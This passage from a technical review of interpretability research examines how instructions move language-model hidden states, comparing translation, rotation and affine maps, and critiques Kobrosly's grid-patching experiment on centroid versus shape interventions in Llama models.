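| Number | about 1,250 sentences with numbers | numbers mentioned | 5 numerical tasks, such as comparison |
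| EmoSet | 1,600 images | 4 kinds of content | 8 emotions |
| StyleTransfer | 1,920 images | 4 scenes | 7 styles |
| COCO | 1,000 photographs | whether there are people | how many people |

EmotionalStory contains 30 stories for every combination of topic and emotion, so grouping the stories by topic does not also group them by emotion. This makes it possible to tell whether topic or emotion organizes the hidden states.

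The instruction pairs fall into six groups. An open instruction asks for an attribute, and a specific one asks a yes/no question about a single value.

| Group | Source instruction | Target instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Different attributes, both open | What topic? | What emotion? |
| Different attributes, both specific | About a career? | Expresses joy? |
| Same attribute, open to specific | What emotion? | Expresses joy? |
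| Same attribute, both specific | Expresses joy? | Expresses sadness? |
| Irrelevant to open | Capital of France? | What emotion? |
| Irrelevant to specific | Capital of France? | Expresses joy? |

Cheng and Kriegeskorte record the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer. They split the inputs into five parts, fit each map on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once (five-fold cross-validation).

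### Fitting the five maps

Every fit first subtracts each condition's mean from its states. Let **X** hold the centered source states and **Y** the centered target states, with one row per input. Every fit here except translation uses the matching between rows of **X** and **Y**, unlike the Gaussian transport map.

- **Translation** adds the difference of means.
- **Rotation with uniform scaling** first finds the Procrustes matrix **Q** by singular value decomposition of **X**ᵀ**Y**. The scale is s = ⟨**XQ**, **Y**⟩/‖**X**‖², where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the denominator adds the squared entries of **X**. In the two-point example, the quarter turn gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the targets are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so s = 4/2 = 2.
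- **Axis-wise scaling** keeps the same **Q** and computes **Z** = **XQ**. For each coordinate j, it fits the factor sⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼyᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ².
- **The affine map** comes from ridge regression, **M** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**Y**, with λ = 1. This is least squares with a penalty on large entries in **M**. The λ**I** term makes the inverse exist even when there are fewer inputs than dimensions.
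- **The nonlinear map** is a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained for 200 passes through the data to reduce the squared error.

To score a map, let D₀ be the total squared distance between the source and target states of the test inputs, and let Dₖ be the distance that remains after applying map k. The map explains the share

R²ₖ = (D₀ − Dₖ)/D₀,

and its own contribution is R²ₖ − R²ₖ₋₁, the improvement over the next simpler map. In the two-point example, translation explains 64 percent, and rotation with scaling contributes the other 36.

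A contribution can be negative, even though each class of maps is supposed to contain the one before it. The ridge penalty alone can cause this. In the example, it shrinks the affine map so that *a* lands 1.33 units from the centroid instead of 2, which leaves 0.89 of the 28 units unexplained, a contribution of −3 percent. With real data, a flexible map can also fit noise and do worse on new inputs.

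### Translation explains the largest share

Translation contributed the most to explaining the change in hidden states, followed by the affine map and then rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the neural network each added little. This order held in all six groups of instruction pairs.

Translation dominated in the early layers, and the other maps contributed most in the final ones. But the early changes are tiny, so translation's large share there accounts for little movement. D₀ is only 0.01 to 1 percent of the source states' total squared length in the early layers, compared with 10 to 100 percent at the top.

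Rotation and affine maps contributed more when both instructions were yes/no questions. A translation may capture less of the change between such instructions. For example, when the question changes from joy to sadness, the answer changes from no to yes for a sad story and from yes to no for a joyful one. If these changes move the hidden states in opposite directions, they partly cancel in the mean shift.

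OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in its early layers than Llama3 and Qwen3 did, and more on rotation, scaling and nonlinear maps. In its middle layers, it also relied more on affine maps. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama3 and Qwen3 encode an instruction in a few dimensions, while OPT spreads its effect over many. However, OPT is the only one of the three without instruction training, and it received the text in a different format. BLIP-2 contains the same OPT model, yet it relied more on translation in its late layers than the other two image models did.

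To see how many directions take part in the rotation, Cheng and Kriegeskorte counted the singular values of **X**ᵀ**Y** above 1 percent of the largest. The count was highest for EmotionalStory and tended to be lowest for Llama3. Because the largest value sets the threshold, one very strong direction can lower the count even when the others are still important.

The maps did not depend much on the wording of the instruction. For Llama3 on EmotionalStory, maps fitted to three paraphrases of the emotion question predicted the states for the original wording almost as well as maps fitted to that wording, except in the earliest layers. Changing the texts mattered more. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps on EmotionalStory and tested them on WritingStyle, translation explained much less in the deeper layers. The maps transferred better from WritingStyle to EmotionalStory.

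### What the least-squares argument explains

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give a mathematical reason for combining a fixed vector with a matrix. An instruction reaches later tokens only through attention, so its effect on token *i* within a block is the difference **δ**ᵢ between the attention output with the instruction and without it. The single vector with the smallest total squared distance to the **δ**ᵢ is their mean. They choose a matrix **M** to minimize Σᵢ‖**Ma**ᵢ − **Wδ**ᵢ‖², where **a**ᵢ is the attention output without the instruction and **W** is the weight matrix that processes it next. Unlike the vector, the matrix can produce a different correction for each token.

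Mazzawi and colleagues built both corrections, the vector and the matrix, into the weights of Google's small Gemma 3 1B model. On a task that asks for a non-toxic paraphrase of a toxic sentence, the edited model reduced toxicity from 90.5 to 6.2 percent without an instruction, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model with one. On naming capitals, it reached only 47.6 percent accuracy, compared with 79.0 percent with the instruction. They applied both corrections at every layer, so the experiment doesn't show what the vector could do alone.

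The mean is the best fixed vector for any set of differences, even when no fixed vector fits them well. This supports using the difference of means but doesn't imply that translation will explain a large share of the change, which is an empirical finding about these models and instructions.

### More dimensions than examples

Cross-validation leaves 800 to 1,536 inputs for fitting, but hidden states have 2,560 dimensions in OPT and 4,096 in Llama3. The fitting data therefore don't vary along at least 1,025 directions in OPT and 2,561 in Llama3, though a new story's hidden state can have a component along them.

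Translation leaves this component unchanged, and ridge regression sets it to zero. Procrustes rotation keeps its length but turns it in a direction that the data do not determine, which adds error on new stories. Part of the affine map's lead over rotation could therefore come from deleting this component rather than from usefully mixing dimensions. The problem could also be smaller in OPT, where fewer directions are missing, which might partly explain rotation's larger share in that model. The size of the effect depends on how far new states extend outside the fitted directions, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte do not report.

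Axis-wise scaling reuses the **Q** that was best for uniform scaling, so it may miss a better combination of rotation and stretch. The matrix in an affine map adds only a second rotation to axis-wise scaling, because any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation.

The neural network has only 512 hidden units, so its outputs vary in at most 512 directions, and it cannot reproduce every affine map that ridge regression can fit. Its small contribution is therefore a lower bound on what a nonlinear map could explain, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte acknowledge.

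### Which inputs are close together

Explained variance measures how close the mapped states come to their targets. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to examine which inputs end up near one another. The method's basic tool is the representational dissimilarity matrix, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes as a square table with one row and one column for each input. Each entry is the dissimilarity between two inputs' activity patterns, here their hidden states, and the diagonal is zero.

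A second matrix represents the arrangement that would suit the target task. For counting people, its entries are the differences between the counts, so a photograph of two people is close to one of three and far from one of ten. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two matrices, which compares only the rank order of their entries. Another measure, the silhouette score, is (b − a)/max(a, b) for each input, where a is the input's mean distance to others with the same label and b is its mean distance to those with the nearest other label.

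By both measures, the target instruction organized the upper-layer states around the target attribute much more than the source instruction did. When LLaVA-OneVision was asked for a count, for example, its states for the photographs fell roughly in order of the number of people shown.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, found no such consistent benefit from relevant instructions. They trained linear classifiers on states from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, after adding relevant, irrelevant or random instructions to the texts. With GPT-2, instructions of any kind made toxicity and sentiment harder to classify. These models are older and smaller, and most of the states were averages over all tokens. The measures also differ. An instruction could regroup the states without changing the classifier's accuracy, because an invertible affine map can change which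 points are close together without changing what a linear classifier can separate.

### Why translation cannot change the grouping

Translation and rotation with uniform scaling can never improve either distance score. Both have the form T(**x**) = **q** + s(**x** − **p**)**Q**, with s positive. For any two states,

T(**x**ᵢ) − T(**x**ⱼ) = s(**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)**Q**,

because **p** and **q** cancel. Since **Q** preserves length,

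‖T(**x**ᵢ) − T(**x**ⱼ)‖ = s‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖.

The map multiplies every distance by the same positive number s, which preserves their order and therefore the Spearman correlation. In the silhouette score, a and b both scale by s, which cancels. Translation is the case where s = 1 and **Q** is the identity.

The proof requires ordinary Euclidean distances, which do not depend on a common baseline, as *Representational models* points out. Correlation-based measures do depend on it, and *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* warns brain-imaging researchers about the effect on their conclusions. Angles also depend on the baseline. For example, the state (1, 0) points in the same direction as (3, 0) and is 45 degrees from (1, 1). After adding (0, 1) to all three, the first state is 27 degrees from the second and 18 degrees from the third, so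 its nearest neighbor by angle has changed.

Because of this invariance, a map can explain nearly all of the change and still get the grouping entirely wrong. Suppose four stories combine two topics with two emotions. Under the topic instruction, their states are (±3, ±1, 0), where the first coordinate encodes topic and the second emotion. Under the emotion instruction, they are (±1, ±3, 10). Each state moves a squared distance of 4 + 4 + 100 = 108, and the shift common to all four accounts for 100 of that, or 93 percent. After this shift alone, each story is still closest to the one with the same topic, whereas under the emotion instruction it is closest to the one with the same emotion.

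The remaining 7 percent contains all of the regrouping. Shrinking the topic coordinate to a third and tripling the emotion coordinate reproduces the target exactly. If topic and emotion did not lie along the coordinate axes, reproducing the target could require an affine map.

In the experiments, axis-wise scaling improved both distance scores, but the affine map was the first to come close to the target's geometry. The neural network came closer still, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map had improved on axis-wise scaling.

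The affine fit is a regression from the states under the topic instruction to the states under the emotion instruction. If the topic states contain linearly readable information about emotion, the regression can amplify it and group the stories by emotion, however the model arrived at its own grouping. The fit therefore doesn't mean that the model itself applies an affine map. When asked about emotion, the model derives it from the story and doesn't have access to the states it would have had under the topic instruction.

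Flexible maps can also make two sets of states look more alike than they are, even on new data. In a synthetic test, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares pairs of 64-dimensional point clouds with a known correlation, fitting each map on 50,000 points. On average, Procrustes rotation underestimated the correlation by 0.004, while axis-wise scaling overestimated it by 0.038 and a full linear map by 0.063. The measure differs from those Cheng and Kriegeskorte use, but the result is a reason to be cautious about small gains from the more flexible maps.

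### Patching in the mapped states

To test whether the maps affect behavior, Cheng and Kriegeskorte run the model with the source instruction and replace the last prompt token's state at one layer with its mapped version. The model then writes up to 50 tokens. They test on inputs that were not used to fit the map. The target instructions are all open questions, because a model that always answered yes could score well on yes/no questions.

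A keyword program scores each answer for relevance (whether it addresses the target attribute) and accuracy (whether it gives the right label). The keyword lists include synonyms, so an answer that mentions "starry night" counts as identifying Van Gogh's style. For comparison, the experimenters also patch in the input's real target state at the same layer and position.

Translation changed the answers substantially, and each more flexible map brought them closer to the reference. The largest difference was between translation and all the other maps. The table shows what translation can miss, using LLaVA-OneVision's answers for seven photographs after each patch at layer 22 of 28. The source question was "What is the capital of France?", and the target question was how many people were in the photograph. Without a patch, the model answered "Paris" every time.

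| Photograph | Translation | Rotation with uniform scaling | Affine map | Neural network | Real target state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

After the translation, the model gave the same count for every photograph, so its answers were relevant but accurate only by luck. Rotation produced counts that varied with the photograph and matched the reference in five of seven cases, as often as the affine map did.

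Translation worked much better when the source question was whether there were people in the photograph. The model gave the reference count for four of the five photographs with people, although it still answered "no" for the two without any. Translation was often enough, then, when the source question already concerned people. But in five examples with the same pair of questions, Qwen3-VL never gave a count after translation, gave one twice after rotation, and gave one every time after the affine map.

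Rotation cannot have added information about the photographs. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) proves that if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, an ideal observer can learn exactly as much from rotated responses as from the originals. The source states probably already differed between photographs in ways related to the count, and rotation aligned those differences with directions that the later layers use.

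### Explained variance and behavioral effect

Rotation explains little variance beyond what translation explains, but in the France example, adding it changed the model's output from the same answer every time to mostly correct answers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that the small remainder after translation has a disproportionate effect on behavior.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled case of the same mismatch, in which a small network was trained to detect two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network detected both perfectly on new data and used them in the same way, each for one yes/no output. Yet in its last hidden layer, the linear feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5 percent. Judged by variance, the linear feature would seem about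 ten times as important as the nonlinear one.

Distance matrices have the same weakness. In these matrices, a network trained on both features closely resembled networks trained only on the easy one and differed greatly from those trained only on the hard one. Recovered geometry can therefore score high while leaving out something the model uses, so the patching results matter more here than either measure of the states.

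### The reach of a single position

The patching test changes the hidden state at only one layer and one token. Every other position still contains the effects of the source instruction, even when the experimenters patch in the real target state. The result with the real state is therefore the most that a single patch can be expected to achieve. It may be well below the performance of a model given the target instruction normally, so a map can match it and still be a poor substitute for the instruction.

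The findings also concern sample clouds. When Kobrosly moved the hidden states of several tokens within one prompt, shifting their centroid did not change the answer.

An instruction continues to influence each new token throughout a longer answer, but unevenly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how much a prompt changed the hidden state at each position of a response. The prompt changed the hidden state strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every position. They then trained a steering method that keeps one direction but sets the strength for each token from its current hidden state.

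Steering Llama-3.2-3B toward personality traits did not require varying the strength. When Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the same level of coherence, a constant vector at one layer scored 57.4 for expressing the trait, and varying its strength raised the score to 66.8. But constant vectors at every layer scored 95.8, slightly above prompting at 91.5. The later layers apparently turned the constant vectors into something closer to the uneven pattern a prompt produces.

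Instructions about the format of an answer were harder to replace with steering. In Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, compliance was 11.6 percent with a constant vector at one layer and 11.9 percent without steering. Varying the vector's strength raised compliance to 62.8 percent, compared with 72.5 percent when the instruction was in the prompt. For several kinds of format instruction, training the method to imitate the prompted states barely brought the steered states closer to them, which suggests that these instructions move the states along more than one direction.

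## Moving a cloud of tokens in a yes/no grid

In the instruction experiments, each prompt contributed one hidden state to a cloud, and translation explained the largest share of the movement. Kobrosly instead moves a cloud of several hidden states from a single prompt. The experiment is the most direct comparison of these methods because it applies linear deltas, centroid shifts, shape replacement, Procrustes rotation and Grassmann paths to the same token clouds. Replacing the shape restores the target answer almost completely, while shifting the centroid has no effect. However, the design of the task may explain much of this difference.

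### The grid prompts

Each prompt describes an eight-by-eight grid in words. The rows are A00 to A07, and each row lists the columns B00 to B07 in order with a YES or NO after each. For example, the first row might begin "A00: B00=YES B01=NO". A YES means the row points to that column. The model has to choose which of four descriptions fits the YES marks. The options describe the clean map, the corrupt map, a grid with every mark off and a grid with every mark on.

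In the clean version, each row points to the column with its own number. In the corrupt version, some rows point to a column that another row already points to. The table shows one corner of such a grid, with one changed row. An arrow leads from that row's mark in the clean version to its mark in the corrupt version.

| | B00 | B01 | B02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A00 | YES | NO | NO |
| A01 | NO → YES | YES → NO | NO |
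| A02 | NO | NO | YES |

The row and column labels stay the same in both versions.

Kobrosly wrote 32 such pairs of prompts and gave them to the Llama 3.1 Instruct models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Without intervention, the 405B model chose the right description for every clean and corrupt prompt. The 70B model did so for every clean prompt and 87.5 percent of the corrupt ones. The 8B model was right 25 percent of the time on each version, the same as guessing among four options, so Kobrosly bases the claims about steering on the two larger models.

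The intervention starts from the corrupt prompt and patches the hidden states at selected YES and NO marks at layer 5, which is early in both the 70B model (80 layers) and the 405B model (126 layers). The corrupt cloud is the source and the clean cloud is the target.

Each method defines a path from the corrupt cloud at α = 0 to that method's endpoint at α = 1, and Kobrosly tested 21 points along each path. These paths connect only two recorded clouds. *Manifold steering*, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead fits a curve to the states for all seven days of the week.

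### Recovery of the answer and of the geometry

Kobrosly measures behavior by the gap *g*, the model's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupt answer, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Behavioral recovery is, as usual, the share of the difference in *g* between the corrupt and clean prompts that the patch closes. If *g* is +9 on the clean prompt and −9 on the corrupt prompt, a recovery of one half means that *g* is 0 and the model favors neither answer, not that it got half the answers right.

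A second measure asks whether hidden states at layer 35 have moved toward their clean arrangement. It uses the states of the row and column labels, which the patch doesn't touch, so they can change only if later layers bring in information from the patched marks. After projecting the states to 64 dimensions, Kobrosly takes the plane spanned by a row label's state and a column label's state. For each changed row, the planes for the clean and corrupt columns form a contrast. The average of these contrasts, rescaled to length 1, is a vector **v** that summarizes the geometry of the prompt. Geometric recovery is

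R_geo = (cos(**v**_patched, **v**_clean) − cos(**v**_corrupt, **v**_clean)) / (1 − cos(**v**_corrupt, **v**_clean)).

If the cosine with the clean vector is 0.2 on the corrupt prompt and 0.9 after the patch, recovery is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

The combined score multiplies the two recoveries at each point of the path, so a behavioral recovery of 0.5 and a geometric recovery of 0.6 give 0.3. Kobrosly then computes the area under the combined score as α goes from 0 to 1. This area is large only if behavior and geometry recover together and early. If both measures rose in a straight line from 0 to 1, the area would be one third, so an area of 0.37 is slightly better than linear recovery. One defect of the product is that it is also positive when both measures move the wrong way.

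### The shape restores the answer and the centroid does not

The table covers the main methods. Random rotation turns the centered corrupt cloud toward a random target. Random subspace turns the subspace the cloud spans toward a random target. Equal-norm noise adds random vectors about as long as the difference between the clean and corrupt states. Edge dose, as Kobrosly calls it, swaps in the clean states of a growing number of changed marks.

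| Intervention | Behavior, 70B | Behavior, 405B | Geometry, 70B | Geometry, 405B | Combined area, 70B | Combined area, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delta | 1.006 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.882 | 0.378 | 0.365 |
| Shape replacement | 1.006 | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.881 | 0.375 | 0.362 |
| Procrustes rotation | 1.006 | 0.994 | 0.895 | 0.875 | 0.372 | 0.357 |
| Grassmann path with rebuilt shape | 1.006 | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.881 | 0.373 | 0.361 |
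| Gradual replacement of marks | 1.006 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.882 | 0.211 | 0.181 |
| Random rotation | 0.478 | 0.603 | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Random subspace | 0.130 | 0.230 | 0.612 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Equal-norm noise | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.016 | −0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subspace rotation only | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Centroid shift | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

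The difference between shape replacement and the centroid shift is far too large to be due to chance. In the 70B model, the 95 percent confidence interval for behavioral recovery runs from 0.992 to 1.021 with shape replacement and from −0.003 to 0.006 with the centroid shift. The successful patches also added very little probability to the two unrelated answers. Kobrosly concludes that the effect comes from the shape of the cloud, not from its mean or the size of the perturbation.

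The noise control is weaker than it sounds because a hidden state in the 70B model has 8,192 dimensions, and a random vector's component along any one direction is typically only about a ninetieth of its length. If YES and NO differ mainly along one direction, noise of this size leaves that difference almost unchanged. The control shows that some perturbations of the same length have no effect, but it doesn't test one that changes the difference between YES and NO.

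Ten of the 19 methods that Kobrosly reports recover the answer, but not all ten are separate successes. Two of them, the linear delta and "centroid plus shape", are the same path, as the paper acknowledges. Several others, including gradual replacement and a path that interpolates between each pair of states along an arc, take different routes to the same endpoint, the clean states. Their final scores therefore provide no independent support for the linear delta. These methods can differ only in their routes, which the combined area is meant to compare.

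On that measure, gradual replacement does much worse than the smooth paths, which Kobrosly takes as a sign that smooth paths better capture the geometry. But changing marks one at a time can by itself lower the area. Suppose four marks differ, the method rounds down to a whole number of marks, and both recoveries are exactly proportional to the number replaced. The area for the 70B model would then be about 0.22, close to the 0.211 Kobrosly measured. The paper doesn't separate this rounding effect from a real difference between gradual replacement and the smooth paths.

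### The right marks with the wrong shape

Kobrosly ran more controls to test whether patching the right tokens is enough. Four of them keep the corrupt centroid and the selected marks but use a different shape in place of the clean one. One randomly reorders the clean shape, so that each mark receives the position of another. One reflects the clean shape along a single axis of its own coordinate system. Two take the shape from a different prompt, either its clean or its corrupt version. The fifth control computes the change from corrupt to clean as usual but adds it at other tokens.

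| Intervention | Behavior, 70B | Behavior, 405B | Geometry, 70B | Geometry, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape replacement | 1.006 | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.852 |
| Clean shape from another prompt | 1.009 | 0.992 | 0.718 | 0.847 |
| Corrupt shape from another prompt | 0.024 | −0.001 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| Clean shape in random order | 0.140 | 0.093 | 0.309 | 0.419 |
| Clean shape reflected | 0.004 | 0.005 | −0.032 | −0.004 |
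| Clean change added at other tokens | −0.096 | −0.040 | −0.003 | 0.016 |

Randomly reassigning the clean cloud's points among the marks removes most of the behavioral recovery, even though the set of points stays the same. Patching the right tokens is therefore not enough. It also matters which point each mark gets, as it did for shape replacement in the two-point example.

Kobrosly interprets the success of the other prompt's clean shape as evidence that a solved grid has a portable format. Kobrosly limits this claim because all 32 prompts share the same clean map, so the donor's clean version has the same answer as the recipient's. Testing whether the shape can carry a different relation would require a donor with a different clean map, and the patched model would have to give the donor's answer.

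The geometric scores are less reliable than the behavioral ones. Shape replacement in the 70B model had a geometric recovery of 0.895 in the main run and 0.719 in the control run, although both runs used the same layers and number of prompts. Behavioral recovery was 1.006 in both runs. Kobrosly advises against comparing geometric scores across the runs but doesn't explain the difference.

Geometric recovery can also be high in a model that can't do the task. The 8B model couldn't, but its geometric recovery was 0.922 with the linear delta and 0.818 with random rotation. Restoring the geometry therefore doesn't mean the model can use it to answer. Behavioral recovery means little for this model, because the average gap between the two answers was only 0.029, compared with 9.2 in the 70B model and 14.6 in the 405B model. Dividing by a gap so close to zero can turn small fluctuations into large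 positive or negative ratios.

### When a rotation can reach the target exactly

The success of Procrustes rotation is more informative than that of shape replacement, because a rotation can't send every cloud to every other. As before, **X** and **Y** hold the centered source and target states. A rotation or reflection **Q** satisfies **QQ**ᵀ = **I**, so

(**XQ**)(**XQ**)ᵀ = **XQQ**ᵀ**X**ᵀ = **XX**ᵀ.

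The entries of **XX**ᵀ are the inner products of all pairs of points. The diagonal entries give each point's squared distance from the centroid, and the others also depend on the angles between points. A rotation leaves all these entries unchanged, so it can turn **X** into **Y** only if **XX**ᵀ = **YY**ᵀ. Conversely, if two centered clouds have the same inner products, some rotation or reflection turns one into the other.

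In the two-point example, the centered source points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an inner product of −1, and the target points (0, 2) and (0, −2) have an inner product of −4. Rotations preserve inner products in any number of dimensions, so no rotation can map the source points onto the targets. This is why the quarter turn left the points too close together.

In the grid, Procrustes rotation recovered almost exactly as much as using the clean shape did. The corrupt and clean clouds must therefore have nearly the same inner products, at least in the ways that affect the answer. This is unexpected for clouds that represent different relations, but it could have a simple explanation.

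### Equal numbers of marks switching each way

This explanation is an inference from the paper's descriptions, not one Kobrosly offers. If the patch covers only the marks that differ between the two versions, each changed row contributes two marks, one that switches from YES to NO and one that switches from NO to YES. Equal numbers of marks therefore switch in each direction, however many rows change.

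Write the hidden state of mark *j* as

clean: **p**ⱼ + yⱼ**u**, corrupt: **p**ⱼ − yⱼ**u**.

Here **u** is half the difference between a typical YES state and a typical NO state, and yⱼ is +1 if the mark is YES in the clean version and −1 if it is NO. The vector **p**ⱼ contains everything else about the mark, such as its place in the grid, and is roughly the same in both versions if little else has changed by layer 5.

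Suppose two rows change, so four marks differ. In the plane below, the first coordinate distinguishes YES from NO and the second distinguishes the two rows.

| Mark | Clean state | Corrupt state |
|---|---|---|
| First row, clean column | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| First row, corrupt column | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second row, clean column | (3, −1) | (−3, −1) |
| Second row, corrupt column | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) |

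Both clouds occupy the same four positions, with the two marks in each row trading places. This accounts for many of the results.

The centroid is (0, 0) in both versions, so the centroid shift moves nothing. Its recovery of 0.002 or 0.003 would then be the result of running the corrupt prompt without an intervention, and it wouldn't show whether the model uses the centroid. Kobrosly's control, a random shift of the same size, would also move nothing, and it recovered just 0.001 and 0.003.

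Procrustes rotation succeeds because reversing the first coordinate turns every corrupt state into its clean counterpart. The inner products also match. For the two marks in the first row, the inner product is −9 + 1 = −8 in both versions, because reversing the signs of both first coordinates leaves their product unchanged. The match is exact only if the differences between the **p**ⱼ are at right angles to **u**. If those differences are also small, the corrupt shape is close to the clean shape multiplied by −1. Small differences are plausible at layer 5, because Llama models handle position inside attention instead of adding it to the hidden states, so two YES marks start out with identical states wherever they appear.

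The explanation also fits the two methods that rotate only the subspace, which Kobrosly calls "Grassmann rotation only" and "Grassmann basis preserve". In the example, both clouds span the same plane, so rotating one subspace onto the other changes nothing, and each mark stays on the wrong side. Both methods recovered 0.008 in the 70B model and 0.006 in the 405B model. Their other reported scores are also identical, so they may be the same intervention.

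The successful Grassmann path must then work because of the step that rebuilds the cloud. The paper describes this step only as following the run's configuration. The path's final scores match those of shape replacement to three decimal places in both models, which suggests that the rebuilt points sit at their clean positions. If so, the result is not evidence that the subspace carries the answer.

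The reflection control fits the example especially well. Reflecting the clean shape along the example's first axis gives exactly the corrupt shape, so recovery should be zero, and measured recovery was 0.004 and 0.005. Reflecting along a minor axis would have kept the difference between YES and NO and probably preserved much of the recovery.

The results with shapes borrowed from other prompts also fit this explanation if the experiment always lists the clean column's mark before the corrupt column's. Every clean shape then follows the pattern YES, NO, YES, NO, and every corrupt shape follows the reverse. A donor's clean shape therefore changes the recipient's pattern to the clean one, while a donor's corrupt shape leaves it unchanged. This alternation could be what carries over between prompts, rather than any representation of a solved grid.

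### Evidence for and against the explanation

Details in the paper suggest that the patch covers only the marks that differ. A donor prompt must have the same number of marks as the recipient, which would serve no purpose if the patch always covered all 64. Gradual replacement changes only the marks that differ, yet its final scores match those of the linear delta to three decimal places in both models. If the linear delta also replaced the other marks, the scores would probably differ at least slightly.

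The third detail is that Procrustes rotation works. If the cloud included a mark that is YES in both versions, its inner product with a mark that switches from YES to NO would change from positive to negative, which no rotation can reproduce. With many unchanged marks in the cloud, the best rotation would mostly preserve their arrangement and get the switched marks wrong.

The conclusion about the centroid follows from a weaker assumption. If every row has exactly one YES, both versions have eight YES marks and 56 NO marks, so their centroids would nearly coincide even if the patch covered the entire grid.

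Other results fit less well. With equal numbers of YES and NO marks, a random reordering puts the right kind of state at half the marks on average. If recovery were proportional to the number of correct marks, it would be around one half, but it was 0.140 and 0.093. The model may need most of a row to be right before its answer changes, or the reordering may lower recovery by mixing up information about position.

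The random rotation results are ambiguous. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation would turn the direction between YES and NO almost perpendicular to the original. The later layers could then no longer distinguish which of the changed marks are YES, so neither answer would have an advantage. Recovery would be about one half without restoring any of the clean relation, and the observed values were 0.478 and 0.603. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation between prompts of about 0.33, compared with 0.04 for the linear delta in the 70B model. But moving the cloud to a random subspace should also remove the difference between YES and NO, and it recovered only 0.130 and 0.230. This explanation does not obviously account for the gap between the two interventions.

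The released prompts and code would show which marks the patch covers. Replacing each corrupt state xᵢ with its mirror image through the centroid, 2x̄ − xᵢ, could also test the explanation without clean states. If the corrupt shape is the clean shape reversed, this should restore the clean answer.

Another test could use a source grid of all NO and a target grid of all YES. Every mark would have to move by nearly the same vector, 2**u**, so the centroid shift should recover the answer and shape replacement should do almost nothing. The opposite result in Kobrosly's grid would then reflect the choice of prompts, and neither result would be a general fact about relations or token clouds.

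### Orientation as a measure of relations

The first half of Kobrosly's paper, before the steering experiment, introduces Plücker sign entropy, a statistic for detecting relations among several tokens. It is based on a determinant computed from the projected hidden states of *k* tokens in a fixed order. The sign of the determinant gives the tokens' orientation, much as three vectors can be left-handed or right-handed. The entropy of these signs is 0 if every group of tokens has the same orientation and 1 bit if the two orientations are equally common. In prompts that state relations among three to six items, the true groups had more consistent signs than scrambled groups in all three models, and the contrast was strongest when *k* equaled the number of items. In the grid, successful patches moved a related statistic toward its clean value. This only weakly supports a link between the two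 halves of the paper, because shape replacement in the 70B model recovered 0.560 of that value in the main run and 1.348 in the control run. Kobrosly doesn't claim that both halves measure the same configuration at the same layer.

### Whether an early patch amounts to editing the prompt

Even if the patch covers more marks than the explanation assumes, patching at layer 5 limits what the experiment can show. The two prompts differ only in their YES and NO marks. If the patch replaces the states at all the marks that differ, before much information from them has reached other tokens, it does nearly the same thing as changing the words in the prompt. A model that can solve the clean grid should then give the clean answer, whatever geometry it uses. The geometric recovery could be incomplete because a little information from the corrupt marks had already reached other tokens.

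*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows how an early patch of this kind works in a different task. Swapping the names in the input reduced the share of correct choices among descriptions from 90.3 to 26.6 percent over 320 items. The paper then copied hidden states from the original run into the swapped run, one layer and one type of token at a time. Restoring the name tokens brought back the preference for the correct description only up to layers 13 to 16, where certain marker tokens take in the names. Restoring the marker tokens before layer 13 had no effect, because they took in the wrong names again.

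Successful patching of the changed tokens at an early layer therefore shows that later layers still depend on those tokens, but the model may not have computed the relation there yet. *Deneb-Vritra* could locate the transition because it patched many layers. Kobrosly's main comparisons all use layer 5, and the paper leaves a systematic comparison of layers to future work.

Because of a related concern, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the hidden state at only one position, the last token before the model's choice. If an experimenter replaces the hidden states at every position of one layer, the later layers receive only states from the other run, so they necessarily produce that run's answer. Kobrosly patches only some positions, but the result is nearly the same if those are the only positions where the prompts differ.

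Patching at a later layer could show whether a patch restores the relation or only the input. By then, the row labels, column labels and final tokens would contain information from the corrupt marks, so changing the marks alone might no longer help. If replacing the shape of some later group of tokens restored the answer while the original YES and NO marks remained corrupt, that would be much better evidence that the shape represents the relation.

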